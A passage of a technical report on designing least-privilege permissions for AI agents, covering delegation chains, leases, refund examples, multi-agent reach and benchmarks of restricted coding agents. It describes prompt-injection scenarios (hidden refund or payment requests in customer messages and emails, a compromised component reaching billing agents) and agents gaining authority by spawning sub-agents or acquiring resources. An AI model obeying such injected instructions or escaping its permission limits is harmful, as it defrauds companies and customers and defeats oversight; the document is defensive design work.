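An agent may split its work among sub-agents. The assistant fixing the build might ask one to read the error logs while it edits the code itself. Surapani and colleagues hold that authority should only shrink as it passes down such a chain. For permissions and end times, this gives two conditions:

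permissions(sub-agent) ⊆ permissions(parent)

end time(sub-agent) ≤ end time(parent)

The sub-agent reading the logs would then receive read access for a few minutes and no ability to write.

OAuth can support this arrangement but does not guarantee it. In token exchange, the issuer's policy determines whether the new token must be narrower than the old one. The new token can list everyone who has acted, with the current actor outermost and earlier ones nested inside. Jones and colleagues specify that a service must base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. An auditor can read the rest of the chain, but the service may not refuse a request because an earlier actor was an agent it distrusts.

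Two drafts address weaknesses in the list. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems share no rules for preserving or validating the list, and proposes several formats. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) reports that OAuth's token types have no consistent way to represent the actor. Until the industry agrees on a standard, delegation between companies will depend on private agreements.

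The issuer must also check whether one set of permissions is smaller than another. This is simple for a list of separate operations but not for detailed requests. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to compare detailed requests, because the meaning of each field depends on the service. In one system, "write" includes "read" and "admin" includes both, while in another they may be unrelated. An issuer that compares only the words could refuse a legitimate sub-agent or let one exceed its parent's permissions, so it needs rules for each service it covers.

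An agent could also get around limits on combinations by creating sub-agents. In Parkinson and colleagues' design, a sub-agent inherits its parent's session history, so an agent that has read private data and untrusted content can't start a fresh sub-agent to publish the results.

### Resources the agent acquires while working

A permitted action can also give an agent authority that nobody granted. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. It places a valid order, pays the right amount and receives what it ordered, but the machine comes with an administrator credential and access to the outside network. Every check on the purchase passes, yet the agent can now do much more than its owner intended. Spending limits don't solve this, because an agent can gain authority from free services too. A refund doesn't necessarily cancel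 the credential either.

Some cloud providers already guard against part of the problem. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires one permission to start a machine and another to attach a particular role to it. Zhu and Wang want a general rule that treats the arrival of any new resource as a fresh authorisation decision. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The agent proposes the acquisition.
2. The system reserves the money or other resources it will use.
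3. The system sends the order to the provider.
4. A broker receives the result and holds it in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. A separate component reads the provider's records to determine what the resource can really do.
6. The system activates the resource only if it fits the task's limits alongside everything else the agent has acquired.

The limits apply to all agents under one controller. If the owner allows one worker, an agent cannot use four aliases to sign up for four free workers. When records are missing or ambiguous, the resource stays in quarantine.

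In tests on five kinds of resource, the system accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases using real container software, both legitimate ones finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, so the results show that the software follows its rules, but are little guide to how often real providers would return something the rules don't cover. Zhu and Wang also prove eight safety properties, assuming that every acquisition passes through the broker and that the broker can read every relevant detail from the provider. The second assumption may be hard to meet with a small provider that publishes little about what its accounts can do.

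The resources an agent acquires can also outlast it. Carleton notes that when a company retires an agent, someone has to take over the documents and records it owns. His draft does not cover how to arrange this, and letting the agent's tokens expire does not assign them a new owner.

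## How are a deployment's needs turned into a permission design?

The issuer can only compare a request with limits that someone has already written. To write these limits, a designer has to find out what the agent's legitimate work involves, then decide which permissions the agent always holds, which it can get temporarily, and which it never gets.

### Recording what the work requires

The designer starts by listing tasks in the words of the people who do them, such as "refund a damaged item". Old tickets and logs show the common tasks, and staff can add rare ones. The designer then breaks each task into operations on resources. To refund a damaged item, the agent has to read the customer's message, look up one order, pay money back on that order and draft a reply. Each operation, with its resource, frequency and consequences, is a *capability requirement*.

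Microsoft recommends building roles around units of about this size, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams. It also recommends separate roles for gathering evidence and acting on it, so that an agent only investigating a fault cannot change anything.

For each requirement, the designer should record:

- how often the work calls for it;
- whether anyone could undo the harm from a wrong use;
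- how sensitive the data is;
- whether it brings untrusted content into the agent's context;
- whether it can carry information out of the company.

Most of these factors also appear in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a Singaporean government agency's guidance for companies. The framework points out that whether an action can be reversed depends on its consequences. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't recall an email to a customer or easily cancel a sale. An agent that keeps memory between sessions can also carry sensitive data from one task into the next.

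Some tasks should come off the list at this stage. IMDA notes that a conventional program with fixed steps does some of them better. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is stricter. It advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### Where each permission goes

The designer can then put each permission in one of four places.

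| Place | Permissions that belong there |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Most tasks need them, and misuse would do little harm |
| Leased envelope | Some tasks need them, and the damage possible during one lease is limited and repairable |
| Per-use approval | Some tasks need them, but a single wrong use could be serious or permanent |
| Ceiling | No legitimate task needs them, or the company could not accept their misuse |

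Frequent use is a reason to put a permission in the baseline, but serious consequences should override it. Parkinson and colleagues apply the same principle to later changes in the baseline. They propose an audit that recommends adding a permission once the agent has leased it in a set share of recent tasks, and removing baseline permissions that have gone unused. The owner decides, and a separate policy can forbid the agent from permanently holding a permission that is acceptable for ten minutes. A permission belongs under per-use approval or in the ceiling if its misuse couldn't be undone.

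IMDA's framework includes a real example of this sorting. Dayos, a company that sells automation for business software, scored each type of internal IT ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

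Dayos classes every action in the first group as fully reversible. That may be true of the setting the agent changes, but not of the consequences. If an access request opens a folder of salaries to the wrong person, an engineer can close the folder again, but the person has already read it. The designer should therefore ask whether anyone can undo the harm, not just the change to the setting.

Doing this sorting by hand works best when the tasks are fairly stable. Software could also compute a permission set from the text of each task, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes. Someone would still have to set the software's limits. If several sets would each be enough for a task, the designer also needs a rule for choosing between them.

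### A constructed example: customer support

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to read orders, draft replies and issue refunds. The agent works around the clock and handles 600 messages a day, 60 of which lead to a refund.

| Operation | Times a day | Could anyone undo the harm? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's message | 600 | Little direct harm, but the text is untrusted | Baseline |
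| Draft a reply | 600 | Yes, staff can discard it | Baseline |
| Read that customer's orders | 600 | No, if personal data leaks | Lease for the open case |
| Send a reply | 600 | No | Per-use approval |
| Refund up to €50 | 54 | Sometimes, and each loss is small | Lease |
| Refund more than €50 | 6 | Sometimes | Per-use approval, then a lease |
| Change the account that receives a refund | 0 | Rarely | Ceiling |
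| Export the customer list | 0 | No | Ceiling |

A company that followed the Australian Signals Directorate's advice would probably not deploy this agent, because the agent reads personal data and pays out money.

Each refund uses a two-minute lease. The share of the day during which the agent can issue refunds is then at most

refunds per day × length of lease ÷ 1,440 minutes

With 60 refunds, this comes to 120 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 8.3%. If the shop recalls a popular product and refunds rise to 900 a day, the leases add up to 1,800 minutes, more than there are in a day. The agent then holds refund authority all the time if requests are evenly spaced, or about 71% of the time if they arrive at random, and more during busy hours. Shortening the lease to 30 seconds would help a little, but refunds might then fail whenever the payment system was slow.

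Even the 8.3% understates the risk, because hidden instructions in a customer's message could make the agent request a lease. If the lease covers refunds in general and the agent can make one call per second, it could issue 120 refunds before the lease ends.

The shop should therefore tie each grant to one order and one amount, and end it after a single refund. The issuer should take the order number from the case record and check the amount against the order, because a manipulated agent could falsify both. With grants this narrow, it matters much less that some lease is always active, because the total at risk at any moment is the sum of the refunds granted but not yet made.

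The designer also needs to check the rows together, not just one at a time. Combined, they let the agent read untrusted messages, see private data and change the state of the payment system, so it needs supervision under Meta's Rule of Two.

For refunds above €50, a staff member provides the supervision. For smaller ones, the shop could rely on a gateway that confirms the customer paid for the order, nobody has already refunded it and the money goes back to the original card. These checks prevent an outsider from diverting the money, but they don't establish whether the item arrived broken, so it is debatable whether they amount to the reliable validation Meta asks for. The shop can limit its losses by capping the total for each customer and each day. A cap on single refunds is not enough, because a dishonest customer could split a €500 claim into ten smaller ones.

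### What an agent can reach through other agents

Moving the refund permission to a second agent would not solve the shop's problem if that agent carries out the support agent's requests. The support agent would have no refund permission of its own, but it would still have refund authority in practice.

Surapani and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the task's read-only limit. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

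The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario in which a company adds a third-party scheduling component to a support agent and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions instead of checking each request. From there, the attacker reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

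To find such routes in advance, a designer can draw the agents as a network. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, adds a link from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The link only counts if the permissions on either side of it span a large enough part of the company. An agent's *effective autonomy* is then everything that it and the agents reachable from it may do:

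E(U) = A(U) ∪ A(V₁) ∪ A(V₂) ∪ …

Here A(U) is the set of actions that agent U may take directly, and V₁, V₂ and so on are the agents U can reach by following links.

To measure how far apart two resources are, Parisel arranges the company as a tree and calculates

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit containing both resources, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on their sensitivity. In Parisel's invented company, two sensitive resources within the finance division are 0.055 apart, while one in finance and one in engineering are 0.219 apart. A link between two agents counts if the greatest distance between their relevant permissions is at least a threshold, which is 0.219 in this example.

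This threshold is useful for finding unexpected connections between departments. It would work badly for the shop, where the support and refund agents are probably in the same department and the link between them could fall below the threshold. Setting the threshold to zero keeps every link but leaves more to review. The method also overstates the danger by design, because it assumes that an agent can make full use of every agent it can reach. Parisel presents it as a conservative screen for configurations that need closer review.

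Approval is a less obvious kind of reach. An agent that can't open a file may still be able to approve another agent's access to it. In one of Parisel's cases, an agent requests a release and writes the evidence that the approving agent reads, so it can influence the decision on its own request. A permission review that covers only which files each agent can open would miss this.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another route, in which an agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent that has it. Designers should therefore list the ability to create or configure agents as a separate permission. Sub-agents can also keep running after their supervisor stops, so the design needs a way to stop them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that no agent be able to change its own privileges, and the ceiling is a natural place for that rule.

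In the shop, the refund agent could accept only a case number from the support agent. It would look up the order itself, apply the same limits and ask the same staff for approval. The support agent could still propose a refund, but it couldn't choose the amount or the recipient.

### Coding agents and unattended agents

The shop's tasks repeat, so a designer can list nearly all of them. A coding agent's tasks vary much more. One may need a new software package and the next a different repository, so nobody can list every need in advance. The envelope therefore has to be wider, and the design relies more on leases to narrow it.

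Parkinson and colleagues give an example with a user who works on 50 repositories, 48 of them private. At rest, the agent can only read the issues in the two public ones. Its envelope covers reading and changing code in all 50 and opening pull requests. The ceiling rules out deleting a repository, changing its administration, and combining untrusted input, private data and public writing. Their proposal also counts extra authority against a limited budget. In a short simulation, the agent first reads the code of a failing build and asks for write access only when it has found the fault. It holds write access for 6 minutes, compared with 20 if it had asked for read and write access at the start. The simulation illustrates the proposal but doesn't test whether real models would plan this way.

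Most code edits are easy to undo because version control keeps the earlier version. A lease on one repository for the length of a task is therefore reasonable, unlike a general lease on refunds. Publishing a package or deploying to production needs stricter treatment because other people may start using the result at once. Meta describes a coding agent that changes production systems with little human intervention. The design stays within the Rule of Two by restricting the agent's input instead of its actions, filtering everything the agent reads by who wrote it.

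An agent that works overnight and asks for approval at one in the morning waits seven hours if its owner starts work at eight. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, requests lapse after 30 minutes, so a request made at night would in effect be refused before the owner could answer it. Meta acknowledges that its rule is hard to apply to background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

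The designer of an overnight agent should therefore settle as many approvals as possible before the owner leaves. The owner might allow the agent to restart one named server up to twice. The agent can prepare other changes as drafts for the morning, and anything else is off limits until then. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and escalate when they are uncertain. This is a sensible default, but the designer has to make sure stopping is safe, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable until someone arrives.

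A fixed plan can also help. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a design in which the model writes the whole plan before it reads any outside content. A separate component then carries out the plan and receives only the tool each step needs. If the first step calculates a total and the second emails it, the component can't send email during the calculation. A role sets an outer limit on what the agent may ever do.

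The owner of an overnight agent could read such a plan in the evening and approve the risky steps. But the plan doesn't protect the data that passes between steps. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises a report from a website and emails it to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't add a step to the plan, but can put malicious text into the email. A fixed plan also works badly when something unexpected happens, and if the agent may write a new plan overnight, the owner won't have approved it.

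### Running the draft policy against real work

A designer can follow all these steps and still forbid something the work requires. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions hinder coding agents. They built Boundary-Bench, software that adds security restrictions to existing tests, and applied it to the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. They tested twelve models, each in a program that let it run commands. Every model attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 runs.

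The restrictions have three axes: which internet addresses the agent can contact, where it can write files, and whether it has the powers of the computer's administrator, known as root. The policy levels combine them as follows:

- *Control*: the agent has root powers, can write anywhere and can contact any address.
- *Non-root*: the agent runs as an ordinary user, with no added limits on files or the internet.
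- *NIST-derived high*: the agent is an ordinary user with no way to regain root powers. It can write only to its workspace and a few temporary and program folders, and can contact only a fixed list of 205 domains and its model's provider.

The strictest level is named after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose catalogue of security controls inspired it. The operating system enforces the limits, and the agent gets no information about them until a command fails.

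| Model | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Rise in cost, control to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33% |
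| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34% |

Under the strictest policy, every model succeeded less often and cost more. The average success rate was about 74% without restrictions, 61% without root powers and 59% at the strictest level, so most of the loss came from removing root. The other two restrictions could lower success by more than two points on their own, because some of the tasks they would have blocked may already have failed without root.

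The restrictions also affected the models differently. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21%. Each task was attempted three times, so small differences between models mean little. Results also depend on the program around the model. When the researchers moved GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI's Codex to Grok's program, its success rate without restrictions fell from 71.9% to 34.5%. A company should therefore test the model and program it plans to use together, under its own policy.

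In the part of the study most useful to a designer, Davidovich and colleagues replayed Terminal-Bench's working solution for each task under the strictest policy, without using an AI agent. Fifty of the solutions still worked. For another 32 tasks, the researchers could write a new solution that complied. The other seven tasks were impossible under the policy. Six explicitly required changes in a protected location, such as installing a program in a system folder, and one needed a file from a blocked website.

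This replay predicted where the agents would struggle. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, the success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to about 2.6 times the unrestricted level. The two groups were about equally difficult before the restrictions.

Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the share of runs that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%, and the share that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per condition on two tasks. The typical cost roughly tripled on both, while the success rate stayed at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds,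 such as building software from source or finding substitute data. A designer who checks only whether tasks succeed would miss this cost.

Counting refusals can also mislead. Internet restrictions produced 90.5% of all blocked actions, but runs that hit one averaged about ten attempts, sometimes because an installer retried automatically. Runs that hit a limit on root powers averaged only 1.4 refusals, yet removing root accounted for most of the drop in success.

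Some apparent failures came from errors in the tests. In one task, agents built a database program correctly in their own workspace, but the checker looked for it elsewhere and failed every run. With a corrected checker, 80.6% of the runs passed. In another task, 13 runs passed even though the model couldn't download the data, because it supplied the expected number anyway. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the results before using them to change a policy.

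The agents in the study could not ask for more access, so the losses reflect fixed limits. Just-in-time leases might recover some of the lost success, but waiting for them would add delay. The researchers also didn't measure how much security the restrictions added, so we can't tell from the results whether the added security justified the lost success.

Before connecting the agent, the shop could use the same method on a month of closed cases, replaying each case's operations against the draft policy in a copy of its systems. The rule that refunds must return to the original card might block legitimate refunds to several customers whose cards expired after they paid. The shop could leave those cases to staff, or allow store credit as a second kind of refund. Either would be safer than letting the agent choose the account. Replay covers only the tasks in the sample, so the designer should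 add rare ones by hand and shouldn't remove a permission just because nobody used it that month.

Deployment follows the replay. The Australian Signals Directorate advises deploying in phases, starting with little access and expanding or withdrawing it as results come in. The requirements will also change. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading, later asks it to fix the problems it finds, and then grants more write access than the new work needs because nobody reconsiders the role. Microsoft recommends a new approval whenever a workflow changes materially, which is also the time to repeat the replay.

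## Does a task always have one smallest sufficient set of permissions?

After identifying the operations a task needs, a designer still has to choose scopes that allow them. Services rarely offer a scope for exactly those operations, so a workable grant usually allows others too. Several grants may work, and there may be no neutral way to decide which is smallest.

### Comparing two grants

Suppose the online shop's order system offers three scopes.

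| Scope | Operations it allows |
|---|---|
| orders | Read orders, track parcels |
| payments | Refund orders, view payouts |
| support | Read orders, refund orders, read customer profiles |

To handle a refund, the agent has to read the order and refund it. It could do this with the support scope alone, or with the orders and payments scopes together.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives a precise way to compare such grants. Let M(s) be the operations that scope s allows. The *footprint* of a grant F, which is a set of scopes, is every operation that at least one of its scopes allows:

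A(F) = ⋃ M(s), for every scope s in F

If T is the set of operations the task needs, the grant is *sufficient* when

T ⊆ A(F)

One grant is smaller than another if its footprint lies strictly inside the other's. A sufficient grant is *minimal* if no sufficient grant is smaller.

In the shop, granting support and orders together would be sufficient but not minimal, because support alone is enough. Both of the original options are minimal. The support scope exposes customer profiles, while the other two scopes expose payouts and parcels, so neither footprint contains the other. Xu calls such grants incomparable. Counting operations would favour support, which has three to the other option's four, but this would treat a customer's profile as no more sensitive than a parcel's location.

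To find the minimal grants, software can list the scopes that allow each operation the task needs:

- read orders: orders or support;
- refund orders: payments or support.

A grant is sufficient if it includes at least one scope from every list. Mathematicians call such a selection a *hitting set*. The software finds every hitting set that would become insufficient if it lost any one of its scopes. It then compares the footprints of these sets and discards any set whose footprint contains a smaller one. The comparison is necessary because a single administrator scope would also pass the first test.

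This search can be slow. Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Authorization Query Problem via Multi-variable Complexity Analysis*, study the same problem for roles, which is to choose roles that cover a task's permissions with few extra ones. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and they show that it stays hard even if each role has at most three permissions. Real catalogues seem to be easier, since none of Xu's searches reached the limit on search length.

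### A narrow grant that writes or a wide one that reads

Xu gives a real example from BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets. An agent that has to read a project's metadata can use either of two minimal grants.

| Scope | Methods allowed | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 27 | 61 |

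The second scope is Google's read-only credential, yet Xu classifies 61 of its methods as changing something. Xu infers this from each method's type and name, so some of the 61 may be harmless queries.

Which grant is safer depends on the rest of the deployment. If the agent reads untrusted content and can send messages outside the company, the wider scope gives an attacker more data to steal. If the agent cannot send data out, the greater danger may be that it deletes or corrupts a dataset, which favours the read-only scope.

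### How often this happens

Xu looked for such cases in the tables that Google and Microsoft publish, which list the scopes (Microsoft calls them permissions) that allow each operation. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods. Microsoft's cover Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data such as email and user accounts.

Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Graph tasks had no single smallest sufficient set of permissions, depending on whether the program acted for a work user, for a personal user or under its own identity. The 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks. Among the 2,822 Google tasks, the rate was 3.2%.

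Xu generated these tasks from the tables and did not observe them in deployments. A Google task is all the methods for one type of resource, and a Graph task is a group of operations whose addresses begin the same way. The percentages therefore describe the vendors' catalogues, and a company's agents could run into the problem much more or less often.

Where there was more than one minimal grant, the grants could differ greatly in size. A program that edits messages in a Microsoft Teams channel can use a grant that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265. In the typical Graph case for work users, the widest grant allowed 3.6 times as many operations as the narrowest.

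Microsoft also gives most Graph scopes a privilege level from 1 to 4, but rivals often have the same level. The levels matched in 67.4% of rival pairs when the program acts for a work user and in 74.4% when it acts under its own identity, mostly because the scale is coarse. Even when one grant's footprint lay strictly inside the other's, the levels matched about 61% of the time.

In one tie, the task is to list and create permission grants for other applications. One scope, DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, reaches 11 endpoints, and the other, Directory.ReadWrite.All, reaches 355. Neither footprint contains the other, because the narrower scope allows something the broader one does not. Few designers would hesitate over this choice, and Microsoft's documentation for creating a grant labels the narrower scope "least privileged". Xu deliberately left such recommendations out of the analysis,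 so a task can lack a unique minimum there even when the choice is easy.

The count of 11 also makes the narrower scope look safer than it is. Microsoft warns that permissions to grant authorisation can let an application give itself more privileges. Both scopes carry this risk because the task involves creating grants, so a designer should consider requiring approval for each use, whichever scope the agent gets.

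Xu examined how often the choice between rival grants depends on priorities by comparing them on four measures of risk: how many operations they allow, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include any administrative operation. In 28.7% of Google pairs and 15.7% to 23.4% of pairs in the two main Graph modes, each grant was better than the other on at least one measure. In nearly all the other pairs, one grant was better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. A designer who accepts these four measures can therefore choose between the grants in more than 70% of the pairs.

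Whether a task has one smallest sufficient set of permissions can change when a vendor adds a scope. In 2026, Microsoft introduced AppRegistration.Create, which lets a program register new applications. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) explains that the scope is meant to reduce overuse of the broader Application.ReadWrite.All. But for Xu's task of managing application registrations, the new scope works only alongside one that reads the whole directory. Together they reach more endpoints than the older scope (297 versus 243), but fewer that change something (20 versus 153). The new scope therefore gave designers another minimal grant without making the old one obsolete.

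### How MiniScope makes the choice

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that chooses an agent's scopes automatically. The software acts as a gateway that blocks any call outside the scopes the user has approved.

MiniScope uses each service's public documentation to find which methods each scope allows. It then arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one below another if the higher scope allows all the same methods and more. This order can contradict the scopes' names. In Google Calendar, MiniScope places the general scope for reading events below the one for reading events on calendars the user owns, because the second allows more methods. But the general scope isn't limited to the user's own calendars, so it may expose more data. The hierarchy doesn't reflect this because it is based only on methods, not on the resources they apply to. Xu's analysis has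 the same limitation.

When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers it. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

minimise Σ cost(s) × x(s)

subject to Σ x(s) ≥ 1 for each planned call, counting only scopes that allow that call

Here x(s) is 1 if the grant includes scope s and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint is the hitting-set condition again. If the agent needs more access later, MiniScope fixes x(s) at 1 for the scopes the agent already holds and finds the addition that increases the objective least.

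By default, MiniScope weights each scope by the number of methods it allows and chooses the sufficient set with the lowest total weight. In the shop, support has a weight of 3, while orders and payments have a weight of 2 each, so MiniScope would choose support. Taking the narrowest scope for each operation would instead select orders and payments, with a total weight of 4. If the shop raised the weight of reading customer profiles from 1 to 5, support would have a weight of 7 and MiniScope would choose orders and payments. The solver is exact in both cases, but its choice depends entirely on the weights.

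The default cost has two other weaknesses. It counts an operation twice if two scopes share it, so MiniScope can choose one scope with five operations over two overlapping scopes that together allow only four of the five. It also handles each service separately. In the BigQuery example, counting everything the scopes allow gives the bigquery scope the lower total, 286 against 565 for the read-only scope. Counting only BigQuery's own methods could favour the read-only scope, because the count would leave out everything that scope can read in other services.

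Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion. They compared its choices with those of language models given the same plans and scope tables. The commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched MiniScope on 70% to 83% of requests, and the open models matched it on 20% to 34%. On average, GPT-5's grants allowed 3% to 12% more methods than MiniScope's, and grants from Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, allowed up to 119% more.

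MiniScope's answer is the standard of correctness in these results. A model that chose a wider read-only scope over a narrower one with write access would count as over-privileged, even if a security team would have made the same choice. Xu's low rate for Google suggests that such choices explain few of the mismatches on Google's applications.

MiniScope also found excess permissions in six of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only but requested scopes that also let it change and delete email. Those scopes allowed 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The companies may have changed these connectors since the study.

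MiniScope's way of choosing scopes added 1% to 6% to the time a request took, whereas asking GPT-5 to choose them cost about $0.063 more per request when a task involved several applications. But MiniScope minimises permissions for the agent's plan, which may not match what the user asked for. If the plan includes an unnecessary deletion, the grant MiniScope chooses will include permission to delete, and the user will have to notice the mistake.

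### How models choose between sufficient grants

Xu also asked six frontier models from different vendors to choose a grant from a list. In the first test, every option was minimal, and the models saw either the scopes' names alone or the names with the number of operations each grant allowed. The second test used 285 Graph tasks. Its options mixed minimal grants with larger ones, and the models had to choose the grant that gave the least additional authority.

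| Options | Chose the fewest operations | Chose the smallest on all four measures | Chose a grant that another option beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All minimal, names only | 54.6% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| All minimal, operation counts shown | 79.9% | 52.9% | 12.9% |
| Minimal and larger grants mixed | 74.1% | 66.7% | 22.1% |

The last column covers cases where another option was better than the grant the model picked on at least one measure and no worse on the others. This is the clearest sign of a poor choice, because no weighting of the four measures would favour the model's pick. A low figure in the middle column is partly unavoidable, since some lists had no grant that was smallest on every measure.

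In the mixed test, the models chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. This is much better than they did in the benchmarks described earlier, but the task was easier because they chose from a complete list and were told to minimise authority. The earlier benchmarks assume that each task has one correct minimum, so they would give a perfect score to nearly all the poor choices in the last column.

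Models made poor choices much less often when they were shown the operation counts, so an issuer that lets a model choose should supply them. Even with the counts, three of the six models chose the narrowest grant at least 95.9% of the time, while the other three chose it only 53.1% to 76.5% of the time. If a company leaves the choice to the model, switching models could change its agents' permissions.

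### Stating which risk comes first

The company must therefore decide which risk matters most in each deployment. The issuer can first discard any grant that another option beats on the risks the company cares about, then rank the rest by the most important risk and use the next one to break ties. The policy might put access to private data first for an agent that reads untrusted content, and the ability to change or delete records first for one that maintains a production database.

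The company could instead build its priorities into MiniScope's costs. For example, a scope's cost could be

cost = methods allowed + w × methods that change something

With Xu's figures for BigQuery, the two scopes cost the same when

286 + 144w = 565 + 61w

This gives w ≈ 3.4. Below that value the solver returns the bigquery scope, and above it the read-only one. Few managers could explain why w should be 3 instead of 4, so a ranked list of risks is easier to review. But with a ranked list, a tiny improvement on the first risk outweighs a large loss on the second. A company can limit this by setting a maximum for each risk.

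Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves a grant. This makes sense when a designer sets an agent's envelope, since there is time to compare them. It is less practical during a task, and Zhu and colleagues warn that people who face too many detailed permission requests may approve them without reading. The designer should rank the alternatives in advance and leave the approver only the cases the ranking doesn't cover.

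The choice between the two BigQuery scopes matters less if the agent must go through a gateway that allows only calls that read metadata.

The issuer can also apply the ranking each time the agent asks for more access, without knowing the whole task in advance. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows of two to eight Google methods and chose the narrowest sufficient grant at each step. In 98.8% to 99.5% of them, the agent ended with a grant that was minimal for the whole workflow. The Graph tables lack the information needed to repeat this test, so the result may not hold for Microsoft's broader, overlapping scopes.

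## Can the permissions a task needs be predicted before it starts?

Comparing grants requires knowing which operations the task needs. When an agent's tasks vary too much for a designer to list those operations in advance, software could read each task's description as it arrives, and the issuer could create only the permissions the description implies.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, published in September 2026 by the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan, points out that predicting permissions before a task starts is practical for agents because their tasks arrive as text, which software can process in well under a second. Predicting them at the start is also more secure because the agent hasn't yet opened any web page or email, so instructions hidden there can't enlarge the grant.

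### Three conditions for each permission

Noyan's design issues a permission only if three separate sources allow it:

1. The *role limit* is a fixed list of the permissions that agents in a department may receive, in effect an envelope for the whole department.
2. The *task classifier* is a small language model that reads the task description and estimates, for each permission, the probability that the task needs it.
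3. The *forbidden combinations* are fixed rules that remove one permission when a dangerous pair would otherwise go out together.

The classifier's estimate has to reach a threshold, and the threshold depends on how risky the permission is. Noyan sorts permissions into three tiers and recommends thresholds of 0.8 for the riskiest tier, 0.6 for the middle one and 0.4 for the safest. The grant is then

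granted = role limit ∩ {p : probability(p) ≥ threshold(tier of p)} − permissions the rules remove

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out from the company database why yesterday's orders failed. The classifier might give a probability of 0.9 to reading the database and 0.7 to making web requests. Both permissions are in the riskiest tier, where 0.7 is too low, so the agent gets only database access. If the threshold were 0.5 for every permission, both would have passed. The third source would then have removed web requests, because Noyan's rules forbid combining the two permissions in the engineering department.

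The three sources have different weaknesses. A role limit can't distinguish between two tasks in the same department. The classifier can, but it relies on text that someone may have manipulated. The rules don't use the text, so they are hard to manipulate but rather crude.

### The test on 600 invented tasks

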